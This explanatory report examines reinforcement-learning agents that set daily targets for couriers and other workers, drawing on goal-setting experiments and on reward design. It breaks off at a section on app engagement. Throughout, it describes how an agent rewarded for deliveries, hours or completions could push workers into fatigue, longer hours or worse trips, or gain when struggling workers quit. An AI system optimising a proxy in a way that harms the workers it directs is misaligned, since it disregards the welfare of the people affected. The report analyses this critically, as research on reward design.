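# Reinforcement learning agents that set goals for workers: reward design, proxy measures and safeguards

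## What a goal-setting agent is and why goals change how people work

A goal-setting agent is a learning algorithm that chooses a target for a person, observes what the person does, and adjusts the next target accordingly. At work, the target might be a number of deliveries, labelled images or finished case files. The idea combines two fields that arose separately. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how goals affect effort, and computer scientists have developed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent's operator, the employer or platform that deploys it, decides which results count as reward.

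### A courier's day

A courier who delivers restaurant meals by motorbike might open her app at ten in the morning and see a target of 18 deliveries. It rains in the afternoon, she turns down two long trips, and she logs off at eight with 16 done. The app records the 16 deliveries, her hours online and the weather. Overnight the agent combines this with her earlier records and sets a target of 17 for the next day. Her pay per delivery is the same whether or not she reaches the target.

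This courier is invented, but platforms already set similar targets. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* describes a large food-delivery platform in Thailand that offers riders bonuses for meeting daily or multi-day targets, counted in completed orders or hours online. The company sets different thresholds for three tiers of rider, so that less active riders can still reach them. It does not use an algorithm to learn a target for each rider.

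Besides the courier and the operator, the arrangement involves a designer, meaning the engineers who specify which targets the agent may choose, which data it receives and how its reward is computed. The courier and the company can each gain or lose from tomorrow's target, but the agent only maximises its reward formula. That formula could include the company's interest in volume, the customer's interest in a hot meal and the courier's interest in getting home rested, but only if somebody measures each one and gives it a weight. The company's database already records deliveries, but not how tired the courier is.

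### How the agent learns which target to set

In reinforcement learning, the target an agent sets for a courier is its action, and the courier's deliveries that day are its reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose a target based on its data about the courier. A crude policy might lower the target by one after a miss and raise it by two after a run of successes. A learned policy starts with fewer built-in rules and improves by comparing the results of different targets, so the agent must sometimes set a target whose effect it cannot yet predict, partly to collect data about the courier.

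The worker herself belongs to what the theory calls the environment, meaning everything the agent acts on and observes. *Towards a Personalisation Framework for Cyber-Physical-Social System (CPSS)* (2021), a proposal for robots that assist people in workshops, makes this explicit: the robot is the agent, and the worker, the worker's team and the surrounding workshop make up the environment. The policy should achieve the largest expected value of

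r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward now, r₂ the reward at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9 and one step per day, a delivery a week from now is worth a little under half a delivery today.

A contextual bandit is a simpler learner that uses the current situation (rain, a Friday, the courier's recent average) but ignores how its action changes later situations. A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice that includes those changes. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Suppose that with a target of 20, the courier makes 19 deliveries today but is so tired that she makes only 12 tomorrow, while with a target of 16 she makes 16 on both days. A bandit that counts same-day deliveries will settle on 20, because 19 is more than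 16. A learner that models the sequence compares the two-day totals, 31 and 32, and chooses the target of 16.

In a two-month experiment across 30 regions, the Thai platform rotated its couriers' weekly incentive contracts. Sinchaisri found that couriers responded differently to the same contract depending on which one they had worked under the week before. The contracts involved money, so the size of the effect may differ for targets with no pay attached, but an agent that treats each day as independent of the last would miss it.

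The learner with foresight lowers the courier's target only because her exhaustion reduces deliveries. If she could ride exhausted for months without slowing down, it would have no incentive to lower the target either. Deliveries are a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Worker welfare is broader. It is how well the worker's life goes through the work, including pay, effort, health, strain, autonomy and their own considered aims.

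### Why a goal works when no money depends on it

A number on a screen can change how people work even when there is no penalty for missing it. The standard explanation is the goal-setting theory of the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. It holds that specific, difficult goals lead to better performance than easy goals or a request to do one's best, provided the goal is within the person's ability and the person accepts it. A goal directs attention to one activity and away from others. It also prolongs effort by giving people a definite point at which the job is done.

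Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, explained why stopping short is unpleasant. They argued that people judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to their goal, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, retells one of their problems, in which Sally and Trish each stop, very tired, after 35 sit-ups. Sally's goal was 31 and Trish's was 39, so Sally succeeded and Trish failed. If y is output and g the goal, satisfaction depends on y − g and falls more steeply below zero than it rises above it. Heath, Larrick and Wu also argued for diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional unit of shortfall hurts less than the one before. Someone two deliveries short therefore has a strong reason to make one more, while someone fifteen short has hardly any, which helps to explain why very high goals fail.

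Field evidence supports the emotional part, though it comes from leisure rather than work. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, a large study, found that runners' satisfaction follows this pattern around their time goals, with an additional jump at the goal itself.

IZA World of Labor's *Goal setting and worker motivation*, a review of the research, describes an experiment in a library where temporary workers had to find and reshelve about 35,000 books without knowing that researchers were watching. Output rose by 15% when workers had a goal, whether librarians assigned it or workers chose it. Output was highest with a goal of 150 books and lower, by about the same amount, with goals of 100 and 200. Workers assigned an easy goal had lower output than workers with no goal.

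That inverted U is the commercial reason to use a learning algorithm, because the right goal depends on the person. The IZA World of Labor review notes that adjusting goals individually is expensive because management needs an exact measure of each worker's ability. It also warns that unequal goals can cause resentment among colleagues. An algorithm that learns from daily records removes much of the expense but does not address the resentment.

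### Goals in the field and online

The largest gains in output come from small cassava-processing firms in Ghana. Cettolin, Cole and Dalton (2024), in *Improving Workers’ Performance in Small Firms*, randomly divided 425 firms into three groups. In 110 firms, nothing changed. In 105, workers learned to record how many bowls of cassava they peeled. In the remaining 210, workers kept the same records and, for the last four of eight weeks, each morning also chose how many bowls to aim for. Their pay did not depend on reaching that target.

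Workers with goals peeled 0.82 more bowls a day than workers who only kept records, an increase of 16%. The increase came partly from speed, as output per hour rose by about 8%, and partly from shifts that were 8% longer. On a day of six and a half hours, that is about 30 extra minutes (the paper's introduction gives 40), although the estimate for time is statistically weaker than the one for output.

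The gain also depended heavily on how firms paid. Workers on piece rates raised output by 32%, while those on flat pay showed no reliable change. There was no bonus for meeting the goal, but piece-rate workers earned money for every extra bowl. Cettolin and colleagues interpret this as suggestive evidence that goals helped with self-control, letting people do what they already had reason to do. They estimate that piece-rate workers earned about $40 more a month and their firms about $319 more.

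Four months later, 10% of the workers with goals agreed that goal setting had caused them stress and worries, while 14% of the record-keeping group said the same of measuring their output. Life satisfaction did not change detectably. These results are encouraging, but they concern a mild kind of goal, one that the worker picks each morning and can miss without consequence. The 51% of workers who fell short more often than not peeled on more days than their colleagues in the first two weeks, and on fewer days from the third week on. Most of these differences are not statistically significant, but the researchers suspect some discouragement.

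In *The Effect of Reminders for Self-Set Goals on Productivity*, Abel, Harigaya and colleagues (2025) asked 10,187 volunteer village farming advisers in Rwanda by phone how many farmers they planned to register for subsidised supplies in the coming season, how many they would train, and how many training sessions they would hold. A random half then received three text messages reminding them of their answers. Over the whole sample, the effect was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But about half of the messages went out after the work was largely finished. Among advisers whose reminders came in time, an index of the three outcomes rose by 0.08 standard deviations. That figure is less secure than the full-sample result because the researchers had not planned the split and the timing was not random.

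The effect of timely reminders on the advisers followed the same inverted U. Abel and colleagues ranked goals by how far they exceeded each person's results from the previous year. Reminders did not help people whose goals were at or below the previous year's level. They worked best for goals roughly 30% to 80% above it, where registrations rose by 7.6% and the number of farmers trained by 9%. The effect on both counts disappeared for goals that were, on average, more than double the previous year's result. Inspections of demonstration plots and records of other duties showed no loss of quality or neglect of other work, both common worries about numerical targets.

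In Rwanda, the researchers used a half-hour survey, which included personality questions, to try to predict who would set a goal in the effective range. Their model was right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A learning agent that sees daily responses would have far better data, but it would have to get them by trying goals out on people. It also matters for such an agent that even the advisers with the most effective goals fell far short of reaching them.

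The crowd-work experiment is the least encouraging. Rechkemmer and Yin (2020), in *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting*, recruited 659 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and trained them to judge the nutritional content of meals from photographs. One group had no goal. The other six had a goal about test scores, what to learn, or how many practice questions to do, either assigned or chosen by the worker. Pay was flat. Among people with goals, those with a learning goal rated the lessons as more helpful than the others, though no goal group's ratings differed reliably from those of the group without one. Learning was the same across all seven groups, as was accuracy on real tasks two days and a week later.

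Workers told to complete at least nine of ten practice questions did many more of them than anyone else. Yet among people who finished all ten, those with the assigned goal improved by 1.01 correct answers on a twelve-question test, while those in groups without a practice goal improved by 1.22. Because these people chose to finish for different reasons, the comparison cannot prove that the assigned goal made practice less useful. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that many workers did just enough to meet the goal. An agent rewarded for the number of practice questions completed would still have received a high reward for assigning it.

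The three experiments hint that a goal mostly strengthens a reason for working that the person already has. The effect was large with piece rates, slight among volunteers and absent among strangers on flat pay, but the settings differ in too many other ways to be sure. Cettolin and colleagues also cite a library experiment in which workers produced 14% to 16% more with goals they chose themselves, including in a group whose only incentive was the goal.

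### The question for the worker

The results above leave unclear how workers fare when an agent learns which goals raise a measured quantity. In Ghana, the measured quantity and piece-rate earnings rose together and reported stress stayed low, but part of the rise came from longer hours. In Rwanda, the goals that produced the most were ones that people usually missed. An agent rewarded for output would tend to settle on such goals, and if Heath and colleagues are right about shortfalls, these goals work partly by disappointing people. Performance and well-being can also depend on different things. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers under algorithmic control, found that either a sense of fair exchange or a sense of mutual loyalty could sustain performance, but that well-being depended mainly on loyalty. Workers also adapt, sometimes by gaming the target.

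There is little direct evidence on goal-setting agents. People chose their own goals in Ghana and Rwanda, and researchers fixed the assigned goals in advance in the crowd-work experiment, so no algorithm learned to set goals in any of these studies. *Set a Goal for Yourself?* (Min, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that goals without bonuses raised food-delivery couriers' effort, but the couriers set those goals themselves. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that suggesting randomly chosen completion dates raised the share of cases finished on time at Peru's environmental enforcement agency by about 4 percentage points. Having an algorithm instead of managers assign the cases lowered that share by 5 points.

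The experiment in *The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes* (Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a learning agent. It used about 12,000 Mechanical Turk workers in two rounds. In the first, an algorithm learned which kinds of worker pressed keys fastest under which pay scheme. One scheme was a bonus that workers lost if they scored under 2,000 points. In the second round, matching schemes to individuals raised output 29.3% above that of workers on a fixed wage, while giving everyone the single best scheme raised it 23.9%. The advantage of matching over the single best scheme came mainly from people who had also worked in the first round. However, each worker had only one scheme during a ten-minute round, and the algorithm chose it once, from the worker's characteristics, rather than repeatedly adjusting a target to that person's responses. *Enhancing Workplace Productivity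 and Well-being using AI Agent* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning to improve both productivity and well-being, but relies on simulated data.

No published field trial appears to have both used a reinforcement learning agent to set goals for paid workers and measured the workers' welfare. Much of what is known about how such agents behave over weeks and months comes from apps that set step goals for people who want to walk more. Those people share the agent's aim, but a worker such as a courier may not.

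## Defining the decision problem: what the agent observes, chooses and predicts

Before a goal-setting agent can learn, its designer must specify what it records about the worker, which targets it may set, how often it may change them, how far ahead it counts rewards, and how it predicts the worker will respond.

### State: how much of the past to keep

The state is the agent's summary of the situation when it picks a target. In a Markov decision process, the state must contain all the information from the past that would help the agent predict what happens next. No summary of a person meets that standard, so the designer has to judge which omissions matter.

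A simple rule can set goals using only a person's recent output. In *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017) set each step goal at the 60th percentile of a person's last nine daily step counts. In their example, the ranked counts are 1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, 5,890, 6,402, 7,301 and 10,103. The 60th percentile is the sixth value, 5,890, which the rule rounds up to the next multiple of 25, so tomorrow's goal is 5,900. Each new day's count then replaces the oldest one. If the oldest count was 1,250 and the person now walks 7,000 steps, the next goal is 6,425.

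This rule does no learning and has no reward to maximise. Its difficulty is fixed in advance, since someone whose habits do not change will reach about 40% of the goals. It is easy to run, easy to explain to the person whose goals it sets, and a sensible benchmark for more elaborate methods. But a courier's target falls by the same amount whether she made few deliveries because she was ill, because it rained or because restaurants had few orders. The rule also does not use past goals, so it cannot detect that a person gives up when goals are hard.

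A designer could add features such as the weather, recent targets and hours online to the state, but each one requires more data. Five features with four levels each make 1,024 possible states. At one target a day, an agent would need nearly three years to see each state once with a given courier. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) that learning methods from robotics need thousands of interactions, while an app that helps someone through physiotherapy gets tens to hundreds.

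One remedy is to summarise the past in a few quantities drawn from a theory of behaviour. For the Thai delivery riders, Sinchaisri uses the effort it takes a rider to get back on the road, which falls after a week of frequent work, and the income the rider has come to expect, which rises after a well-paid week. A generous bonus therefore helps the following week's contract by building a routine but harms it by raising expectations. The platform's database doesn't contain either quantity, but an analyst can estimate both from its records of active days and earnings.

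Fatigue is harder to infer. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) models patients using health apps and assumes that every day the app observes the patient's capacity to engage, for instance through a short questionnaire. A patient has little reason to mislead such an app, but a courier may well misreport her fatigue if she knows that her answer will affect tomorrow's target or fears that the company will hold it against her.

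### Action: the size, metric and deadline of a goal

Most of the research on goals concerns their size. An agent usually chooses a goal from a limited menu, such as 14 to 22 deliveries, and a longer menu gives it more options but also more to learn. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), a theoretical work on where to place targets so that people improve most, shows that displaying another target can reduce total improvement. For example, a courier who would stretch to 20 deliveries if that were the only target may settle for 17 once the app offers a badge for it.

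The metric and the deadline have received less attention, but Sinchaisri's experiment outside Bangkok in July and August 2025 varied both. In each month, the regions had one week without a special bonus, then two weeks in which each region had one of four contracts or none. Two contracts set daily targets, one for hours online (including some at peak times) and the other for completed orders. The other two were "streak" contracts, which paid only if riders met a daily requirement for hours or orders on several days. Everyone in a region had the same type of contract in a given week because riders compete for the same orders, so a bonus for some would have affected the rest.

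*Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Workers*, Sinchaisri's draft of the results, reports that none of the contracts reliably changed riders' average hours or orders compared with weeks without a bonus. Three of them did raise the share of offered trips that riders accepted, by 3.2 percentage points under daily order targets, 3.5 under streaks of hours and 6.2 under streaks of orders. Daily hours targets had no reliable effect on that share.

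The result for order targets makes sense, because a rider with an order target misses a chance to get closer to it each time she turns down a trip, whereas a rider with an hours target qualifies by being available. Higher acceptance means fewer meals waiting for a courier, which benefits the platform, but riders may take more long or badly paid trips that they would otherwise have refused. The experiment measured activity, earnings and cost, but not strain or satisfaction, so it cannot show whether the bonus made up for those trips.

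Deadlines affect when people stop working. In the conference slides *Designing & Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, Sinchaisri (2026) reports that 58.8% of riders who reached a daily order target stopped within the next three orders, and more than one in five stopped exactly at the target. Some would have gone home around then anyway, but the tendency to stop was much weaker under streak contracts. An agent rewarded for deliveries could therefore learn to choose streaks. A tired rider might prefer the daily target, which gives her a natural point to go home and costs her only one day's bonus if she falls ill.

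### Time step, horizon and discount rate

The time step is the interval between decisions. A day suits a courier because her work already has a daily rhythm. Shorter steps produce more data, but each observation contains less information, and a person needs time to act on a target before the agent can judge it. Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, encountered this problem with a program that assigns goals to simulated workers. The occasional random actions used in conventional exploration could end a worker's contract before the worker accomplished anything. They instead gave some workers a random goal at the start of a round and kept it until the end, which made learning more efficient.

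Longer intervals between decisions can work as well as shorter ones. CalFit, a phone app that sets daily step goals, revises its plan once a week because an earlier simulation found this as effective as revising it daily. The goals still vary from day to day within the week. Weekly revision would also let a worker see the week's targets in advance and plan around them.

The horizon is the period over which the agent adds up its rewards, and its length can change which policy looks best. Adams and colleagues compared adaptive goals, set by their percentile rule, with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day among 96 inactive, overweight adults over 110 days. Some participants earned a dollar for each goal they met, while others received similar sums for staying in the study. Over the whole period, people with fixed goals increased their walking by an average of 2,630 steps a day and those with adaptive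 goals by 2,149, a difference that chance could explain. But daily steps declined faster in the fixed-goal group, by 18.3 each day compared with 7.7 in the adaptive group. Adams and colleagues conclude that adaptive goals did better because that group was ahead by the end.

If both declines followed straight lines, the adaptive group overtook the fixed-goal group only around day 100. An agent that maximised total steps over the four months would have chosen the fixed goal. One that maximised total steps over a year might have chosen the percentile rule if the trends had continued, which is unknown.

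A discount factor, γ, limits the horizon more gradually than a fixed cutoff, by giving later rewards less weight. With daily steps, the effective horizon is about ten days when γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when it is 0.99. Even at 0.99, a harm that appears a year from now gets less than 3% of its full weight, so a back injury that builds up over several years would barely affect the agent's choices, even if the reward included it. But raising γ further makes the agent rely more on predictions about the distant future, where its model of the worker is least reliable.

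The operator and the worker may also have good reasons to discount the future differently. In Sinchaisri's model, the platform maximises this week's payoff plus δ times next week's. The payoff is the value of riders' availability and completed orders minus the cost of bonuses. A platform that expects most riders to leave within months has little commercial reason to set δ high for any one of them. A rider has more reason to weigh the future, because physical harm from the work can stay with her after she leaves.

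### Predicting how the person will respond

Unlike the percentile rule, CalFit predicts how goals will affect a user's steps. Each week, it fits a separate statistical model to each user's past steps and goals. The model includes a term for how reaching a goal today makes reaching later ones more likely. CalFit then searches for the sequence of goals that the model predicts will produce the most steps.

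*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) reports a ten-week test of the CalFit app on 64 staff members at the University of California, Berkeley, all of whom wanted to become more active. After a first week in which everyone received the same rising goals, 34 people got goals from the algorithm and 30 got a constant goal of 10,000 steps. Daily steps fell in both groups, by an estimated 390 with the algorithm's goals and 1,350 with the constant goal, a difference of 960 (95% confidence interval 90 to 1,830).

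The decline does not prove that the app made people walk less. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the goals and the novelty of the app had inflated walking in the first week, so the trial has no natural baseline. It can only compare the two kinds of goal, and a difference in difficulty weakens that comparison. Participants averaged about 7,300 steps in the first week, so the constant goal was more than a third above their level, whereas the algorithm set lower goals. By the tenth week, the CalFit group was reaching its goals on 34% of days and the constant-goal group on 19%. The trial did not test a constant goal of 8,000 or the percentile rule, either of which might have done as well as the algorithm.

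In an earlier simulation of a weight-loss programme, almost half of the participants lost at least 5% of their weight under the more sophisticated method, compared with about a quarter under a percentile rule. This result is a reason to compare the two methods directly in real people, but it cannot replace that comparison.

A model trained on past data can also misjudge the effect of a target. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing recommends a programme to drivers each day to help them complete more orders, then adjusts it according to how they respond. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2019) calls this a typical reinforcement learning task, but warns that unrecorded factors such as special events also affect drivers. Suppose the platform sets high targets on concert nights, when drivers are busy anyway. A model without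 data on the concerts will attribute the extra trips to the targets. To address this, the paper builds a simulator with separate components for the drivers, the platform and the hidden influences. Randomly varying some targets is a more direct solution, though some workers would then receive targets the agent does not expect to suit them.

#### A manager for simulated workers

Shu and Tian's program, M3RL, was an early attempt to formalise the whole relationship between a manager and its workers. The manager offers each worker a contract consisting of a goal and a bonus. It does not know what the workers like or what they are good at, so it keeps a record of how often each one has completed each goal at each bonus, and uses recent behaviour to guess what the worker is trying to do now. Its reward at each step is

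r = Σᵢ Σ_g 1[worker i reaches g] × 1[g is the goal assigned to i] × (v_g − bᵢ)

where v_g is what goal g is worth to the manager, bᵢ is the bonus promised to worker i, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the manager receives the value of every assigned goal that a worker completes, minus the bonus.

In one of the two test environments, workers collect resources from a map. Each item is worth 3 to the manager, which can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A worker values its favourite resource at 1 and the others at 0, and pursues the goal with the highest sum of personal value and bonus. A worker therefore prefers another resource to its favourite only if the manager offers a bonus of 2 for it, because a bonus of 1 makes the two equally attractive.

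The formula has no term for worker welfare. When a worker completes a goal for a given bonus, the manager earns the same whether the worker enjoyed the work or hated it. Workers' preferences matter only because the manager may have to pay larger bonuses for work they dislike. Their choices depend only on value and bonus, so the model also leaves out effort and fatigue. Shu and Tian show that a manager can learn to direct workers whose preferences it cannot see, but their experiments don't measure how people would fare under such a manager.

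#### People who struggle with delayed benefits

Nofshin and colleagues model the person's psychology in more detail. They study tasks, such as physiotherapy, that demand repeated effort long before they bring any benefit. They represent the person's situation as a chain of steps towards a goal, with an exit for quitting permanently. Effort is unpleasant but may move the person forward, while skipping it risks losing progress or quitting. The person plans sensibly but may discount the future so steeply that the plan never reaches the goal.

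In a simplified case where every effort succeeds, the value of pressing on with k steps left is

V = Gγᵏ − B(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

where G is the value of reaching the goal, B is the unpleasantness of each effort, and γ is now the person's own discount factor. Let G be 10 and B be 1, and let quitting be worth nothing. With five steps left, a patient person with γ at 0.9 values pressing on at 1.8 and continues. A person with γ at 0.5 values it at −1.6 and quits, though the same person would continue with only two steps left, where the value is 1.

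The agent can temporarily make the person more patient, for instance with an exercise in imagining the future, or make the effort less unpleasant. A goal-setting agent could also shorten the chain by setting a nearer target. The agent receives a reward when the person reaches the goal, a penalty when the person quits, and another penalty each time it intervenes.

The best policy depends heavily on the person. In one example from Nofshin and colleagues, a very impatient person who finds the task only mildly unpleasant receives help at every stage except the last. An equally impatient person who finds it very unpleasant receives none until one step before the goal, presumably because earlier help would be wasted. This is efficient, but it withholds support from the person who finds the task harder. An employer using a similar agent could end up giving encouragement and easier targets only to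 workers who are likely to respond.

The model also assumes that failing to pursue the goal is a mistake. That is reasonable for a patient who has said she wants a working shoulder. But a courier who ignores a target of 20 deliveries may have decided, correctly, that the extra money is not worth another two hours in traffic. An agent built on this model would treat her decision as impatience and try to correct it.

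### When a bandit is enough

A contextual bandit is a good choice when today's target has little effect on how the worker responds tomorrow. It needs less data than a learner that plans ahead, and its decisions are easier to check. Designers can give it some memory by including recent history in what it observes. Pulick and colleagues note that several health apps already do this, for example by recording how many prompts a person recently received. The bandit can then learn to set lower targets for tired couriers, though it still doesn't account for the tiredness that today's target will cause.

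History matters more when work has intermediate stages. In Shu and Tian's second environment, the manager receives a reward of 10 for a finished item and nothing for the materials or parts that go into it. Their manager earned more in both environments than one that ran a separate bandit for each worker. A bandit favors jobs with immediate reward, so it gets no signal to assign workers to gather materials. Their manager also had information about the whole team, so the difference cannot be attributed to foresight alone.

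The most relevant evidence from real workers comes from the Thai riders. Sinchaisri's abstract reports that their responses depended on the previous week's contract, but the draft results are less clear. Across all 30 regions, knowing the previous contract did not significantly improve predictions of hours, orders or acceptance, although the result for hours was close to significant (p = 0.059). The pooled results were also consistent with chance in a test that randomly reshuffled the contracts.

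The dependence appears only when the regions are divided into three groups of ten, by whether the platform led, matched or trailed its rivals. It was strongest where competition was close. There, streaks of orders raised acceptance by 22.5 percentage points among riders who had daily hours targets the week before, and lowered it by 0.7 points among those who had daily order targets. Sinchaisri argues that the effects are real within each group but run in different directions, so they cancel out in the total.

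That is possible, but the data are limited. According to the experiment's schedule, each switch from one contract to a different one the next week occurred only once in each group of regions. The 22.5-point rise and the 0.7-point fall therefore each depend on a single region in a single week, after statistical adjustment. The best and worst sequences also differed by less than two minutes of working time a day. The results justify recording the previous contract as part of the state, which takes almost no effort, but not building a complex system for planning sequences of contracts, at least until a larger experiment repeats the finding.

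Simulation provides stronger support for planning ahead. Pulick and colleagues tested several algorithms on simulated patients generated from a model fitted to data from a trial to reduce prolonged sitting at work. Simple or short-sighted rules were adequate for some types of patient, but other types benefited considerably from planning. In the worst cases, the planning algorithm's regret (the reward it lost compared with the best possible policy) was between a third and a half of the next-best algorithm's. Testing on simulated patients probably favors an algorithm designed around assumptions similar to the model's, so the advantage may be smaller with real people.

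### When people stop taking part

An agent can influence only people who are still using it. In the CalFit trial, 31 of the 64 participants went at least a week without opening the app. Among the other 33, daily steps did not fall for those given the algorithm's goals, but fell by 1,500 for those given a constant goal. The result for all 64 deserves more weight, because the figures for the 33 leave out people whom the goals may have discouraged from using the app.

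A designer can include dropout in the state in two ways. Nofshin and colleagues make it permanent: once people reach the exit, they never return. Pulick and colleagues instead treat engagement as something that rises and falls. For a single kind of request, their model is

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + cdₜ + noise

Here x is the person's capacity to engage, and a is how much of it carries over to the next day. The variable u is 1 when the agent makes a request, and d is 1 when the person complies, so b is the effect of being asked and c is the effect of complying. A higher x makes the person more likely to comply, so what the person does today changes what they are likely to do tomorrow. The paper calls this "endogenous" adherence.

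Suppose that being asked is slightly tiring, with b at −0.3, and that complying builds confidence, with c at 0.5. If someone starts with x at 0, their chance of complying is 50%. The next day, it will be about 55% if they complied and about 43% if they didn't. An agent that plans ahead would sometimes make an easy request, or none at all, to keep the person engaged. If complying is tiring instead, c is negative and even a run of successes can wear the person out. The agent therefore has to learn whether complying builds a person's confidence or tires them.

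In this model, the chance of complying never falls to zero, so no worker leaves for good. This fits couriers who switch off the app for a month and then return, but a permanent exit better describes employees who resign. A platform may need to model both kinds of departure, with a risk of permanent departure that grows as engagement falls.

The designer must also decide how to count days without work. If the agent maximises average deliveries per active courier, its reward rises when a slow courier gives up, because the average no longer includes her. Counting every absence as zero deliveries removes that incentive, but treats a holiday as a failure. Recording planned leave separately, and counting only unexplained absences as zero, avoids both problems.

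Penalizing the agent when workers quit protects only those who can afford to quit. A courier who is still paying off her motorbike may keep working under targets that make her miserable, and the agent's data would still show perfect attendance.

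## Choosing what the agent is rewarded for

The reward determines which targets the agent learns to choose. It has to be a number that the operator's computers can calculate for every worker after every decision. Researchers often start from the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) cites this hypothesis and defines reward design as replacing an original reward, often one that arrives too rarely to learn from, with a more informative one. That definition suits a task with an undisputed goal, such as a robot reaching a door, but a courier and her platform may disagree about the original reward itself.

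An agent can also learn more from a measure that is available quickly. If it receives a reward every evening, it gets about 90 rewards to learn from for one courier in three months, compared with one if it waits for a quarterly health check. But quick measures tend to be counts of activity, and the outcomes people care about most usually appear late or are never recorded.

### Completed tasks and goals met

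A count of completed tasks is available within minutes and costs nothing to collect. Shan, Mamoulis and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Deep RL Framework for Task Arrangement in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, used task completion as a reward for a system that recommends small paid jobs to online workers. When a worker arrives, the system suggests one task or a ranked list. One learner in the system earns a reward of 1 if the worker completes a task and 0 if the worker skips everything. Shan and colleagues describe this part of the system as being "for the benefit of workers", but the platform also benefits because it takes a commission on each completed task. A second learner earns a reward equal to the improvement in the quality of the customer's results. The system weighs the two learners' estimates against each other when it picks a recommendation.

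Treating completions as a benefit to workers is defensible if they choose freely from a list, because people presumably pick the tasks they prefer. But the reward is 1 whether a task pays a cent or a dollar, so it does not increase when a worker earns more from the same number of completions. The system can still learn that people like well-paid tasks, because pay is one of the features it uses to predict what a worker will accept. Treating completions as a benefit is even harder to defend when an agent sets targets. If a courier makes two more deliveries because the app told her to aim for 20, those deliveries are poor evidence that she wanted to make them.

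Task counts also leave out what workers do to raise them, such as skipping breaks. A ride-hailing driver quoted in *Beyond Riding* (2025) said that drivers give up bathroom breaks while working towards a bonus, because a few seconds can decide whether they catch the next ride.

Operators may prefer to base the reward on money, which can make workers' pay count against it. In *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025), a model of platforms that offer single jobs to gig workers, the operator's reward for a job is its revenue minus the worker's pay. In *RideGym* (2026), a testing environment for ride-sharing algorithms, the dispatch system's reward is higher for longer trips with more passengers and lower when passengers travel slowly or take detours. The formula includes passengers' time partly because unhappy passengers may not come back, but it has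 no term for the driver.

Rewarding the agent for the number of goals met seems fairer to the worker, because output beyond the goal earns no credit. Published agents with this reward are hard to find, but platforms pay people on the same principle. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) gives the example of an Uber bonus that requires drivers to complete a set number of trips without rejecting one or going offline in between. A driver who stops one trip short gets no bonus. An agent rewarded this way would receive the count only at the deadline, and the count would not reflect how close the worker came to the goal or how hard the goal was. Leaving out difficulty is the more serious problem, because the agent chooses the goal.

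### Hours online and earnings per hour

Hours online measure availability, which the app can track continuously. More couriers online means shorter waits for customers, and the platform pays little for an idle courier if it pays by the delivery. For the courier, an hour without orders is an hour lost. *Data-Driven Simulation of Ride-Hailing Services using Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the difference in perspective neatly. It trains simulated drivers whose reward depends on trip distance, pickup distance and a weekly bonus, minus a penalty for active time that represents what the driver's time is worth. An agent rewarded for hours online would add to its score what these drivers subtract from theirs. (As the Thai riders' results suggested, hours targets and order targets also differ in how they affect the trips people accept.)

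Earnings per hour come closer to what a worker wants, but the result depends on which hours count. Suppose a courier earns $60 in ten hours online and spends six of them on deliveries. She earns $6 per hour online, or $10 per hour of delivery. An agent rewarded for earnings per delivery hour is not penalized for the four hours she spends waiting. An agent rewarded for earnings per online hour has a reason to reduce waiting, but it would also rate a single hour at $12 above a full day at $11 an hour, even if the worker needs the larger total to pay rent. Neither measure includes fuel or repairs unless the designer subtracts them.

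Research on food delivery shows how a good result on this measure can hide extra work. *FairFoody* (2022) found high inequality in couriers' incomes in large cities, even after adjusting for their active hours, and proposed a way of assigning orders that spreads income more evenly. *Gigs with Guarantees* (2022) compared that method with two alternatives. FairFoody produced the most equal income per logged-in hour, with a Gini score of 0.09 on a scale where 0 is perfect equality. But couriers worked an average of 3.26 hours to deliver the same orders, compared with 2.31 and 2.19 hours under the alternatives. One of the alternatives was almost as equal, with a score of 0.11. Both papers use conventional optimisation, but a learning agent with the same objective would also be rewarded for equalising incomes by handing out longer journeys.

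An agent that sees only one platform's data also misses the work drivers do for competitors. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied Lyft's introduction of an earnings guarantee and found that drivers worked longer hours, used them more productively, and earned more per hour and per trip. Some of those hours may have come from rival apps, and the paper notes that no widely accepted method can detect this from one platform's data. If so, an agent at Lyft would overestimate how much drivers' total income had grown.

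### App engagement as a stand-in

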